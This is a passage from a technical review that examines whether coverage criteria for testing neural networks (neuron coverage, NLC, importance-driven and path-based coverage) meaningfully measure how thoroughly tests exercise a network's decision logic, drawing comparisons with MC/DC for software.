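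They then measured the effect on six civil aviation systems, three for managing cockpit displays and three for flight guidance. For each system, they generated tests that covered everything achievable in the version with extra variables, then ran those tests on the version without them. On average, the tests covered 70.5% of what was achievable in the second version, with a range of 13.6% to 88.3%. The lowest coverage was for a display manager that consists almost entirely of complicated true-or-false logic. Covering its version without extra variables took 463 tests, compared with 23 for the version with them.

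These results refute the simplest form of the objection, that a score is meaningless if it depends on how the code is written. MC/DC depends on this too, and it is still meaningful. But the comparison also shows a difference between programs and networks. MC/DC fell in these examples because the tests were weaker than the first score suggested. If the programmer should have written "a and b" instead of "a or b", the four tests above would all still pass, while any suite with full MC/DC on the one-line version would expose the mistake.

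There is evidence that this matters for finding faults. *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Gay, Rajan and colleagues, 2016) reports a follow-up on four avionics systems, each planted with hundreds to thousands of small faults. When run on the version without extra variables, tests written for the version with them found between 18% and 99% fewer faults than tests written for the version without them. Gay and colleagues warn that developers have an economic incentive to choose the form that is cheaper to cover. They recommend measuring MC/DC on the version without extra variables, which gives the more demanding score.

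The neuron coverage of the max network fell from 67% to 33% without any such reason. In the rewritten network, each neuron is active on the same inputs as before and contributes the same amount to the output. The lower score does not show a weakness in the tests, and there is no reason to prefer measuring coverage on one version of the network over the other.

Rajan and colleagues propose two remedies for programs. One is to structure the code in a standard way before measuring it, and the other is to use a criterion that accounts for masking however the code is structured. Whalen, Gay and colleagues developed the second in *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. Their criterion counts a condition only if its effect reaches a variable that the tester checks, usually an output. For each condition, there must be one test in which forcing it to be true would change the program's output,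 and one in which forcing it to be false would. When the tester checked only the outputs, suites that met this criterion found between 2% and 88% more faults than ordinary MC/DC suites, and the criterion was far less sensitive to the program's structure.

Similar remedies could help with networks. For example, scaling every neuron so that its highest activation on the training data is 1 would undo the factor of four. This would still leave a choice between measuring the max network in its original form and measuring it with x and y swapped, and neither form is more natural. For a network with millions of weights, nobody knows of a standard form in which one neuron corresponds to one rule.

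### How few inputs can fill the count

Another objection is that neuron coverage can reach 100% too easily to distinguish a thorough test suite from a poor one. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, reached full neuron coverage of LeNet-1, a small network for reading digits, with two inputs. They used a threshold of 0 and generated the inputs with DeepXplore's code, which brightens or darkens an image until several networks classify it differently. They found many more images that the networks classified differently after coverage had reached 100%. Their explanation is that most inputs activate all of LeNet-1's neurons.

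The same paper reports that ten random inputs achieved only 30.5% neuron coverage on average across LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, also at a threshold of 0. That is hard to reconcile with the explanation, because if most inputs activated every neuron in LeNet-1, that network alone would raise the average above 33%. The threshold for the 30.5% figure was probably 0.75. Pei and colleagues published coverage of 32.7%, 33.1% and 25.7% for these networks at that threshold, which averages exactly 30.5%.

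Another widely repeated figure, that 25 random images are enough for full coverage, leaves out part of the experiment behind it. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) reports that Sun and colleagues, who introduced sign-sign coverage, picked 25 MNIST images at random and, wherever an image left a neuron inactive, gave that neuron a value drawn from between 0 and 0.1. The images therefore did not activate every neuron on their own. The result shows a different weakness, that tiny changes in activation can complete the count.

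Coverage saturates at low thresholds, but a tester can avoid this by raising the threshold. Choosing which threshold to use is harder, because a neuron's activation can take any value, whereas a program statement either runs or doesn't. No one has shown that a network's behaviour changes in an important way when an activation crosses 0, 0.2 or 0.75.

Usman and colleagues note that almost every test exercises almost every neuron, and that a network's behaviour changes because the neurons output different values. Activating a neuron once or a few times may therefore not be enough to expose its faults. Their tool, DNNCov, also records how many tests cover each item, because two suites with the same total coverage can distribute their tests very differently. These counts give the tester more detail about neuron activity, but they do not describe what an under-tested neuron does.

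A suite can fill part of the count with only one kind of input. Yuan and colleagues show that images of the digit 1 alone can fully cover one pair of neurons. They also argue that inputs from one or a few classes can saturate top-k coverage, which counts the most active neurons in each layer.

### Too coarse for some errors, too fine for others

One response to saturation is to count smaller divisions of activation, as k-multisection coverage does. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argue that no size of division solves the problem. Adversarial examples are everywhere, even within the small divisions, so they call for still finer ones. Natural inputs are so sparse by comparison that most of the small divisions contain none, so natural errors call for coarser ones.

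*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper by the same group, identifies two assumptions that make coverage useful for programs. The first is that inputs that exercise the same part of a program should tend to succeed or fail together, so the result for one is evidence about the others. The second is that inputs that exercise different parts should differ in ways that matter, so raising coverage brings in rare cases where undetected errors may remain. The first assumption is only a rule of thumb even for programs. With the mistyped condition `x > 0` in the earlier example, (3, 1) and (1, 3) take the same branch, but the program gives the right answer only for (3, 1).

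The assumption that inputs in the same division succeed or fail together is much less accurate for adversarial examples. Suppose a correctly classified photograph of a dog puts a neuron's activation in one section of its range. Altered versions that the network misclassifies may fall into the same section, so marking it as covered gives little assurance that the network classifies other inputs there correctly. The criteria are too coarse in this sense, and smaller sections don't help if each still contains adversarial examples.

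Dividing each neuron's range into many sections makes it hard to use coverage to find natural errors. Each input reaches at most one section per neuron, so full k-multisection coverage needs at least k tests. The DeepGauge experiments set k to 10,000, and the MNIST test set has 10,000 images. For that test set to reach full coverage, every image would have to land in a different section of every neuron's range. Xie and colleagues add that with criteria this fine, many of the inputs needed to raise coverage would trigger nearly the same decision logic. Covering a new section then mostly means finding a slightly different activation value, and natural errors are too rare for the extra sections to lead a tester to them.

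Li, Ma and colleagues supported the argument with an experiment on natural inputs. According to Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, a test set's structural coverage was uncorrelated with the number of its inputs the network got wrong. Xie and colleagues describe the same result as a failure of coverage to distinguish between test sets of equal size with different error rates.

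Li, Ma and colleagues also offer another explanation for the faults that coverage-guided tools had found. These tools typically search for a small change to an existing input that alters the network's answer. If adversarial examples are everywhere, such a search will succeed whether or not it also raises coverage. This fits DeepXplore's comparison, in which adding the coverage term to the search slightly reduced the number of disagreements. Li, Ma and colleagues call their exploration preliminary, so their argument about the two kinds of error is better supported by its reasoning than by the size of the experiment.

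Neuron activity can still be useful to testers. The companion paper uses it to estimate a network's accuracy in a new setting, such as a hospital where labelling each scan may require a biopsy. The method divides the activation range of each neuron in the last hidden layer, just before the output, into 20 sections. It then selects a small sample of the hospital's scans whose activations are spread over these sections in roughly the same proportions as those of all its scans. Doctors would only have to label the sample. In experiments on digit readers, driving networks and ImageNet classifiers, the method needed about half as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision.

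This method uses almost the same units as k-multisection coverage, but it is meant to match how often each section occurs in use, while coverage counts a section the same whether one input in ten thousand reaches it or half of them do. The method depends on activations being statistically related to errors, which the experiments can check without anyone knowing what a neuron means.

### A score that falls when tests are added

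NLC avoids both thresholds and sections by measuring how far activations spread. Kim and colleagues argue that this costs it the properties that make a number a coverage score. Their simplest example involves one neuron and two tests, which produce activations of +10 and −10. The variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers it:

$$\frac{10^2 + (-10)^2 + 5^2 + (-5)^2}{4} = 62.5$$

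The additional inputs might even be important borderline cases. NLC updates the score only when it rises, so it ignores the two new tests here. This rule also makes the score depend on the order of the tests. The score stays at 100 if the tests with +5 and −5 come last, but if they come first, it starts at 25 and rises only to 62.5 when the other two are added.

Kim and colleagues checked whether this matters on real networks by calculating NLC for the same test images in 20 random orders. The table shows how far the lowest score was below the highest:

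| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNet V2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

The effect is small for CIFAR-10 and substantial for ImageNet, which has more varied images. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) also report in *Antidote or Placebo?* that a variant of NLC is sensitive to the order of inputs when applied to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

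NLC also has no maximum, so a tester who gets a score of 3 cannot tell whether the suite is nearly complete or barely started. Nor does it provide a list of unmet requirements to work through. Yuan and colleagues answer that coverage for networks need not resemble coverage for programs, and that developers should make NLC as high as they can. Kim and colleagues accept that this could be useful for an automatic test generator, which only has to pick the better of two inputs, but say it does not help a developer decide when to stop testing.

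Further problems come from condensing so much information into one number. NLC adds up the absolute values in a table of variances and covariances, and very different tables can have the same total. Kim and colleagues give two for a layer of three neurons:

$$\Sigma_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 4 \end{bmatrix} \qquad \Sigma_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

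In Σ₁ the second neuron varies together with each of the others. In Σ₂ the first and third vary together and the second is unrelated to both. The entries of each table add up to 16, so NLC gives them the same score. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant instead, which measures the volume over which the activations spread. The two tables have different determinants, 56 and 48. However, the determinant takes longer to calculate and becomes zero if even one neuron in the layer never varies. Kim and colleagues concede that using it would not solve the fundamental problems.

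Adding up the layers' scores loses information in a similar way. In every network that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer accounted for more than 89% of the total, so the score hardly reflects what happens in the other layers. They recommend reporting each layer separately, much as coverage tools for programs report each file.

Older criteria avoid the main failings because they use thresholds or sections. Later tests cannot undo coverage of a neuron or section, the order of the tests makes no difference, and the total to be covered is known in advance. Yuan and colleagues reasonably object that these cut-offs are arbitrary and discard information. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a criterion without cut-offs could still behave like coverage, perhaps by measuring the volume that the tests have explored. They expect this to need a lot of computation and to be difficult to express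 as a meaningful percentage.

### Coverage, diversity and the power to reveal faults

Kim and colleagues also reject the standards researchers use to judge these criteria. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a more varied test suite should always score higher, and therefore that ordinary test images should score higher than noisy copies of 100 of those images. Kim and colleagues respond that diversity and coverage are different properties. A suite of many unusual cases can be very diverse and still leave most ordinary cases untested.

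How diverse a test suite is depends on how diversity is measured. Two images that look alike to a person can produce very different activations, and images that look different can produce similar ones. Kim and colleagues compared suites by the average distribution of their activations, using a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical. Noisy copies of 100 random CIFAR-10 images differed from the full test set by only 0.00006. When all 100 images came from one cluster of similar images, the difference was 0.011, almost 200 times as large. The choice of the 100 images therefore has a large effect on this measure. But two suites can have the same average distribution even if one contains far more distinct images, so the small difference does not show that the noisy copies are as varied as the originals.

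Coverage also differs from the ability to reveal faults. In ordinary software, a single test that exposes a bug usually has lower coverage than a comprehensive suite in which every test passes. Similarly, a set of only adversarial examples could reveal many errors while exercising little of the network's normal behavior. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless required adversarial examples to score above ordinary test images, and images with harmless adversarial noise to score below them.

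To test the assumption about harmless noise, Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 network by introducing mistakes of the kind developers make, such as badly chosen training settings. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them. Images with adversarial noise that did not change the original network's answers exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the noisy images are better, but it undermines the assumption that they must be worse. Kim and colleagues think such noise pushes images closer to the boundary between two classes, where a faulty version is more likely to give a different answer.

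This weakens some of the evidence for counting neuron activity. Adding adversarial examples to the tests raised coverage under the DeepGauge criteria. If coverage and fault-revealing power are separate, that rise shows that the criteria respond to adversarial examples, but not that they measure how much of the network's behaviour the tests have explored. Kim and colleagues recommend checking criteria against a wider range of faults, ideally ones developers have encountered in practice, and note that no comprehensive collection of such faults exists.

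### A weak claim and a strong claim

The critics' arguments can support a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that nobody yet knows how to interpret today's activation-based criteria as coverage of decision logic. The strong claim is that no criterion based on a network's internal parts can be interpreted that way. Xie and colleagues hold only the weak claim, since they propose their own criterion that is meant to follow the network's decisions. Li, Ma and colleagues come closer to the strong claim when they attribute the problem to fundamental differences between networks and programs. In their companion paper they are more cautious, saying only that nobody had "up to now" found a workable interpretation of what individual neurons do.

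The evidence establishes the weak claim that a score cannot be read as coverage of rules without further information about the network. In the max network, neuron coverage stays the same when a test exercises a new rule and rises when a test exercises no new rule. This three-neuron example does not show how often the same thing happens in trained networks. But reading the score as coverage of rules requires evidence that neurons correspond to rules, and the main evidence offered is that images of the same digit activate more of the same neurons than images of different digits do. The effects of rewriting and the arbitrary thresholds make such a correspondence even less likely. Kim and colleagues' results on test order and missing maximums apply only to NLC, so they are not evidence against neuron coverage.

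The max network is a counterexample to the strong claim. Its first neuron, relu(x − y), is active exactly when x is larger. A criterion could require two tests, one with this neuron active and one with it inactive. A score of 50% would then mean that one of the two rules was untested, and the tester would know which. This criterion counts internal activity, as neuron coverage does, but someone has first worked out which neuron separates the rules.

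One can also define units that stay the same however the network is written. A ReLU network applies a single linear formula to all inputs that activate the same set of neurons. The max network has four such sets, depending on whether x is larger than y and whether y is positive, but the formula always reduces to either "x" or "y". Swapping the inputs or rescaling a neuron leaves these two formulas unchanged. Counting formulas would therefore work here, but it is impractical for larger networks. LeNet-5 has only 268 neurons, but they allow up to about 5 × 10⁸⁰ combinations of active and inactive. Even if someone could list the formulas, each would be a weighted sum of hundreds of pixels, which nobody would recognise as a rule for telling a 3 from an 8.

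A weaker version of the strong claim could still be true. Perhaps nobody will find units in usefully large networks that both have a meaning people can state and determine the network's answers. Rewriting a three-neuron network cannot settle this, and neither can the failures of criteria whose designers never tried to identify such units. The answer depends on how well people can work out what the parts of a trained network do.

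## Coverage of decision paths found by relevance propagation

One response to these objections is to count only the activity that contributes to a network's decision. Xie and colleagues argue that coverage should follow decision logic closely enough that a test that raises coverage has probably made the network decide in a new way. Gerasimou and colleagues point out that a neuron can be very active on a picture of a dog while adding to the score for "cat", and that neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage still count it. They want testers to focus on the neurons that most influence the answer, which they call high-risk neurons.

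An earlier criterion, DeepPath, treats a chain of connected neurons as a path. According to Guo and colleagues, it records which neurons along the chain are active. Xie and colleagues object that such a path shows only how neurons are connected, and that its relation to the decision is unknown. They and Gerasimou and colleagues therefore use layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for explaining a network's answers, to find the neurons that matter to a decision.

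### Dividing a score among neurons

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method to show which pixels led a classifier to its answer. It starts from the score of the predicted class and works backwards, dividing the score among the neurons of each layer in turn. A neuron's share is its relevance:

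$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i, w_ik is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer, and R_k is the relevance of neuron k. The sum in the denominator runs over all the neurons that feed neuron k.

Suppose two neurons with activations 2 and 1 feed the output, with weights 1 and 3. The score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, and the relevances are 2 and 3. The second neuron is less active but contributes more to the score. With an activation threshold of 1.5, neuron coverage would count only the first.

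The relevances in each layer add up to the original score. If the second neuron's activation of 1 came from two inputs that contributed 4 and −3, its relevance of 3 would split into 12 and −9. A negative relevance is evidence against the predicted class. The 12 is larger than the score itself, which can happen when contributions nearly cancel. If they cancelled exactly, the formula would divide by zero, so Gerasimou and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator.

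Unlike activation counts, relevance and DeepCon's score stay the same when someone rescales a neuron without changing what the network computes. But relevance still depends on how the network is written. For the input (3, 1), the three neurons of the max network have relevances 2, 1 and 0. In the version with x and y swapped, they have relevances 0, 3 and 0.

Bach and colleagues warn that a division of the score that adds up correctly is not unique and may not be meaningful. For example, two inputs might contribute 8 and −3 to a score of 5. The formula gives them relevances of 8 and −3. Splitting the score in proportion to the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs, would give about 3.6 and 1.4, which also add up to 5 but don't show that the second input lowered the score. Bach and colleagues define their method as a set of constraints that several formulas can satisfy, so two testers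 using it could select different neurons. Researchers also dispute how faithfully relevance scores describe a network's computation.

### Combinations of important neurons

Gerasimou and colleagues used relevance in a criterion called Importance-Driven Coverage. The tester chooses a layer, usually the last one before the output, and adds up each neuron's relevance over all the training data. The m neurons with the highest totals are the important ones. A clustering algorithm then sorts each important neuron's training activations into groups of similar values. The method chooses the number of groups using a standard measure of how well separated they are. In the experiments, each important neuron had between two and four groups.

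The unit counted is a combination of groups, one from each important neuron:

$$\text{IDC}(T) = \frac{\text{number of combinations reached by at least one test}}{\text{number of possible combinations}}$$

If one important neuron has two groups and another has three, there are six combinations, and a test suite that reaches three of them has 50% coverage. Counting combinations addresses the problem of the clown mistaken for a car, because if the "red" and "nose" neurons were both among the important ones, the criterion could show that no test had strongly activated both.

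The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of important neurons, m. In the experiments, six important neurons produced between 64 and 486 combinations, and twelve produced between 4,096 and 69,984. Using all 84 neurons in the last hidden layer of LeNet-5, with two groups each, would produce about 1.9 × 10²⁵. Each test reaches exactly one combination, so the 10,000 MNIST test images could cover at most 14% of 69,984 combinations. The score therefore depends heavily on m. For LeNet-4, the ordinary test images covered 58.8% of the combinations with six important neurons, 26.9% with eight and 13.5% with ten.

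Coverage also depends on the layer. With four important neurons, coverage of LeNet-4 was 33.9% in the first layer tested, 81.6% in the second and 86.0% in the third. Gerasimou and colleagues take this to confirm that deeper layers extract more meaningful features. A tester needs to know which layer and how many important neurons a coverage score is based on.

To check that relevance had picked out the right neurons, Gerasimou and colleagues altered the most relevant pixels of each test image, up to a tenth of the total. They then compared how far the activations of the important neurons moved with how far those of an equal number of randomly chosen neurons moved:

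| Network | Important neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| LeNet-4 | 4.79 | 1.09 |
| LeNet-5 | 4.18 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 112.03 | 47.22 |
| Dave-2 (steers a car) | 2.83 | 1.16 |

The random comparison is valuable, but it shows only that the selected neurons respond more strongly to the selected pixels, not whether they have more effect on the network's answer. The formula also favours neurons with large activations, which have more room to change.

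A second experiment added copies of the test images with noise in either the most relevant 2% of pixels or the same number of random pixels. With six important neurons, coverage of LeNet-4 rose from 58.8% to 65.8% with noise in the relevant pixels and to 64.2% with noise in random ones. For Dave-2, it rose from 19.1% to 28.5% and 26.0%, respectively. As expected, coverage rose more with noise in the relevant pixels for every network, while most of the older criteria usually rose more with random noise. But noise in the relevant pixels raised coverage by only about 1 to 2.5 percentage points more than random noise did, and most of the increase came from adding noisy images of either kind.

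Gerasimou and colleagues found that adversarial examples raised coverage somewhat more than noisy images did. Coverage of LeNet-4 rose by 3.2 points when they added noisy images that the networks mostly still classified correctly, and by 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the attack, when they added adversarial examples instead. This comparison is more informative than DeepGauge's, which had no harmless images as a control.

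The criterion uses the same important neurons for every input, so it may leave out a neuron that is crucial for one rare class but has low total relevance over the whole training set. It also leaves out neurons in other layers.

### Building a path for each decision

Xie and colleagues instead select neurons in every layer, separately for each input. They model their criterion, Neuron Path Coverage, on path coverage for programs and build it in four steps.

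The first step is to find the critical decision path of each training image. In each layer, the most relevant neurons join the path, starting from the top, until their combined relevance exceeds a fraction α of the network's score:

$$\sum_{i \in \text{path}} R_i > \alpha \times \text{score}, \qquad \text{with every } R_i > 0$$

If the score is 10 and the five neurons in a layer have relevances 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1, then α = 0.7 puts the first two neurons on the path, since 5 + 3 is more than 0.7 × 10. With α = 0.9, the path also includes the third. The width of a path is the average share of each layer's neurons that it includes. It should be small enough that paths can be used to tell decisions apart, but large enough to include the neurons that matter.

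Xie and colleagues then sort the images that the network puts in the same class into k clusters with similar paths. They do this because a network may recognise members of one class, such as yellow cats and brown cats, in different ways.

The third step merges the paths in each cluster into one abstract path. Each neuron gets a weight equal to the share of the cluster's paths that contain it, and only neurons with a weight above a threshold β remain. If β is 0.8, the abstract path includes a neuron that appears in nine out of ten paths but not one that appears in half of them.

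The abstract paths of all the classes together form what Xie and colleagues call the decision graph. With ten classes and four clusters per class, it contains 40 abstract paths. They compare it to a program's control-flow graph, but a control-flow graph also contains the conditions that send an input one way or another, such as `x > y`. The decision graph lists the neurons on each path, without a condition that a person could read.

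### Two scores

The structure-based score measures how closely a test's path matches the abstract paths of the class the network predicts. For each layer, the similarity of two paths is the number of neurons on both paths divided by the number on at least one. If a test's path contains neurons 1, 2 and 3 in a layer and the abstract path contains neurons 2, 3 and 4, they share two of four neurons, so their similarity in that layer is 0.5.

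Since similarity can take many values, Xie and colleagues divide the scale from 0 to 1 into m equal buckets, as surprise coverage does with unfamiliarity. With 200 buckets, a similarity of 0.5 falls into bucket 100. A test can fill one bucket for each abstract path of its predicted class in each layer. For n classes, k clusters per class and L layers, the score is

$$\text{SNPC}(T) = \frac{\text{number of buckets filled}}{n \times k \times L \times m}$$

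The activation-based score has the same total but uses the values of the activations. For each cluster, it finds the training image whose path is most similar to the test's. It then measures the distance between the two images' activations, using only the neurons on the cluster's abstract path. These distances also go into buckets, up to a maximum the tester chooses. Two tests that use the same neurons can therefore fill different buckets.

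### Switching off the path

The most direct evidence that these paths matter comes from an experiment in which Xie and colleagues set the outputs of selected neurons to zero and counted how often the network's prediction changed. They used five networks, including one trained on SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs, and one trained on ten classes from ImageNet. The table gives the results for the value of α that they chose for each network:

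| Network | Path width | Path switched off | All other neurons switched off | Top fifth of path switched off | Bottom fifth of path switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1, MNIST | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% | 99.1% | 49.0% |
| SADL-2, CIFAR-10 | 20.9% | 100% | 0% | 9.1% | 0.6% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% | 97.9% | 22.6% |
| AlexNet, SVHN | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% | 99.96% | 16.0% |
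| VGG16, ImageNet | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 6.2% |

Switching off the neurons on the path changed almost every prediction, while switching off all the others usually changed very few. On CIFAR-10, for example, VGG16 gave the same answer for 99.9% of images when only the neurons on the path, about 18% of the total, were still working.

Several factors could explain this contrast even if relevance does not find the decision logic. A neuron that outputs zero for an image has zero relevance, so it is never on the path, and switching it off changes nothing. Neurons with negative relevance are also off the path, and switching them off removes evidence against the predicted class. Both effects make the prediction more likely to stay the same when off-path neurons are switched off. Xie and colleagues also used this kind of experiment to choose α, although the contrast is large for most of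 the values they tried.

The figures near 100% are less striking than they look. Switching off a whole hidden layer would make the network give every image the same answer, which would change 90% of its predictions if there were ten equally common classes. The MNIST network may show a similar effect, since switching off the top fifth of its path changed 99.1% of predictions, more than switching off the entire path did at any value of α.

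Xie and colleagues do not report switching off random sets of neurons of the same size as the path. Without this control, we can't tell how many predictions would have changed just because that many neurons were missing. A more demanding control would switch off an equal number of the most active neurons in each layer. If that changed just as many predictions, relevance would add little to the activation counts it is supposed to improve on.

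Comparing equal fifths of the path comes closest to such a control. In all five networks, each fifth had more effect than the fifth with the next lower relevance, so relevance ranks the neurons on a path in a useful order. But the size of the effect varied widely, even between the two CIFAR-10 networks. Removing the top fifth changed 97.94% of predictions for VGG16 and 9.13% for SADL-2.

Xie and colleagues conclude that all the neurons on SADL-2's paths are important, but the neurons may instead be able to substitute for one another. If so, no small group of neurons on the path determines the prediction. Removing each of the five groups separately changed 9.1%, 7.7%, 3.3%, 2.4% and 0.6% of predictions, a total of about 23%, while removing all five together changed every prediction.

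None of the settings that Xie and colleagues tried gave the ImageNet network paths that were both narrow and complete. Its paths contained 41.1% of the neurons at α = 0.7. At α = 1 they contained 98.8%, so the paths of images from different classes were 97.9% similar. At the lower values of α, switching off the neurons outside the path changed between 12.5% and 13.9% of predictions.

### Do the clusters represent different rules?

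If paths record decision logic, images that the network classifies for the same reason should have similar paths. Xie and colleagues calculated the average similarity between the paths of two images in the same class, the same cluster, different clusters of one class, and different classes:

| Network | Same class | Same cluster | Same class, different clusters | Different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
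| SADL-1, MNIST | 0.628 | 0.708 | 0.381 | 0.391 |
| SADL-2, CIFAR-10 | 0.486 | 0.524 | 0.260 | 0.232 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.316 | 0.320 |
| AlexNet, SVHN | 0.478 | 0.524 | 0.298 | 0.300 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.549 | 0.546 | 0.331 | 0.322 |

Both paths and plain activations are clearly more similar within a class than between classes. On the similarity scale used here, the overlaps in DeepXplore's digit experiment are roughly 0.79 for the same digit and 0.38 for different digits, a wider gap than the 0.63 and 0.39 for paths on MNIST. A gap between classes is therefore not enough to establish that paths capture something activations miss. The networks and calculations differ, so the comparison doesn't show that activations are better.

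Xie and colleagues see the clusters as evidence of different decision logic within a class. On MNIST, images of the same digit from different clusters had paths about as dissimilar as those of images of different digits. The images in each cluster also looked alike. One cluster contained 4s that resembled 9s, and another contained slightly slanted 5s.

However, clustering algorithms group similar paths by design, so paths should be more similar within clusters than between them whether or not the clusters represent separate rules. The averages also do not fit four clusters of equal size, because a quarter of all pairs would then be in the same cluster and the average similarity within a class would be about 0.46 rather than 0.628. Either most images of each digit were in one large cluster, or the averages come from different samples of images. If one cluster dominates, the others may contain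 unusual images rather than represent equally important ways of recognising a digit.

Clustering did not increase average similarity on ImageNet, which was 0.549 within a class and 0.546 within a cluster. In the switching-off experiment, a single abstract path per class, containing 17.7% of the neurons, did about as well as the four-cluster version that Xie and colleagues chose, whose paths contained 49%. Switching off either kind of path changed at least 99.8% of predictions, and switching off the remaining neurons changed less than 2%.

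Merging worked better on SADL-2. Its abstract paths contained only 5.4% of the neurons, but switching those neurons off changed 98.2% of predictions. Many images in a cluster therefore depend on a small set of shared neurons. It is still unclear what those neurons respond to.

### Errors and balanced outputs

Xie and colleagues also tested whether their scores rise when a test suite contains more errors. They took 1,000 ordinary images and replaced 1% to 10% of them with images the network got wrong, so every suite was the same size. Both path scores usually rose with the share of errors, whether natural errors or adversarial examples, and did so more steadily than the older criteria. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5 and k-multisection coverage also rose with natural errors, but not always with adversarial examples.

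The graphs show the direction of these changes but not their size. Xie and colleagues divided each change by the range of changes for that criterion, so a rise of a tenth of a percentage point can look as large as a rise of ten points. A tester who saw only a suite's score could not use these results to tell whether the suite contained many errors.

Another experiment tested whether coverage is higher when a suite's predictions are spread evenly over the classes. For suites of 500 images, the correlation between this balance and coverage on the four networks tested ranged from 0.82 to 0.97 for the structure-based score and from 0.14 to 0.91 for the activation-based score. For suites of 100 images, the structure-based score's correlations were less consistent, ranging from −0.06 to 0.99. Xie and colleagues explain the negative results by noting that a small suite can have unbalanced predictions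 and still contain many different paths.

A strong correlation between the score and the balance of predicted classes is useful, since a suite whose images are all predicted to be in one class tests very little. But the correlation follows largely from how the score is defined. Each class has its own buckets, and a test can fill only those of its predicted class. With ten classes, a suite whose predictions all fall in one class cannot score above 10%, whatever the paths represent.

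### What the percentage is a share of

To interpret a coverage number, we need units with a known meaning, a known total, and a link to the decision. Path coverage does best on the third condition. Relevance accounts for the weights that carry each activation forward, and the switching-off experiment at least tests whether the chosen neurons affect the answer, which neuron coverage does not do.

The structure-based score counts degrees of similarity to the abstract paths, although Guo and colleagues describe it as the proportion of unique paths exercised. The total number of these degrees, or buckets, is known. For the MNIST network, it is 8,000 per layer (10 classes × 4 clusters per class × 200 buckets). Suppose a suite contains 40 tests, each perfectly matching a different one of the 40 abstract paths. By the standard of path coverage for programs, the suite has exercised every path in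 the graph. But each test fills at most four buckets per layer, one for each abstract path of its class, so the suite fills at most 160 of the 8,000 and scores no more than 2%.

The percentage also depends on the number of buckets. If four tests have similarities of 0.52, 0.55, 0.61 and 0.9 to one abstract path in one layer, they fill three out of ten buckets, or 30%. With 200 buckets, the same tests fill four, or 2%, even though they exercise the same neurons as before.

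Some buckets may be impossible to fill. In a layer with ten neurons, similarity is always a fraction with a denominator of ten or less. Only 32 such fractions are greater than 0 and no greater than 1, so at most 32 of the 200 buckets, or 16%, can be filled. Larger layers allow more values, but nobody knows which of them real inputs can produce. Programs can also have paths that no input can take, but an engineer can sometimes read the code and prove that a path is impossible.

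An empty bucket gives the tester little to act on. Filling it might require an image that the network classifies as a 7 and whose path is between 51.5% and 52% similar to the third abstract path in layer two, and nobody can describe such an image in advance. Xie and colleagues call their criterion interpretable because an explanation method identifies the key neurons, but knowing which neurons contributed most doesn't reveal the rule they carry out.

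The max network illustrates that difference. If we treat its output as the score and set α to 0.7, four inputs have these paths through its three neurons:

| Input | Relevances | Neurons on the path | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 4, 1, 0 | first | return x |
| (3, 1) | 2, 1, 0 | first and second | return x |
| (3, 2.5) | 0.5, 2.5, 0 | second | return x |
| (1, 3) | 0, 3, 0 | second | return y |

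The first three inputs have three different paths even though they follow the same rule, and the last two share a path despite following different rules. Raising α to 0.9 gives those two different paths, but then (3, 2.8) has the same path as (1, 3). Relevance measures how much each neuron adds to the output, while the rule depends on whether the first neuron is active, so even knowing each neuron's exact contribution can fail to identify the rule.

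The graph also has no path for a rule that no training image triggered, because every abstract path summarises how the network handled training images. Xie and colleagues allow for such "unknown logic", which they expect to appear as low similarity to every known path. An image that triggers such a rule could fill an empty bucket and raise the score. But a test suite can reach a high score without triggering the rule, and the list of empty buckets does not show that the rule exists.

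They also describe "incorrect logic", as when a picture of a dog follows a path that belongs to cats. The structure-based score can miss this error because it compares each test only with paths of the predicted class. If the network mistakes the dog for a cat and the picture's path closely matches a typical cat path, the picture may fill only buckets that ordinary cat pictures have already filled. Coverage would then stay the same, even though the test had exposed an error.

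### Later criteria based on important neurons

Later work still uses important neurons but finds or counts them differently. In *Neuron importance-aware coverage analysis for deep neural network testing*, Guo, Tao and Huang (2024) choose neurons by their cumulative contribution to decisions on the training data, then measure how differently those neurons behave on a test input. They report up to 14.7% better accuracy than earlier measures of this kind at identifying inputs that reveal errors. Their method can rank individual inputs, for example to decide which to label first, and the ranking is useful even if nobody knows what the neurons mean.

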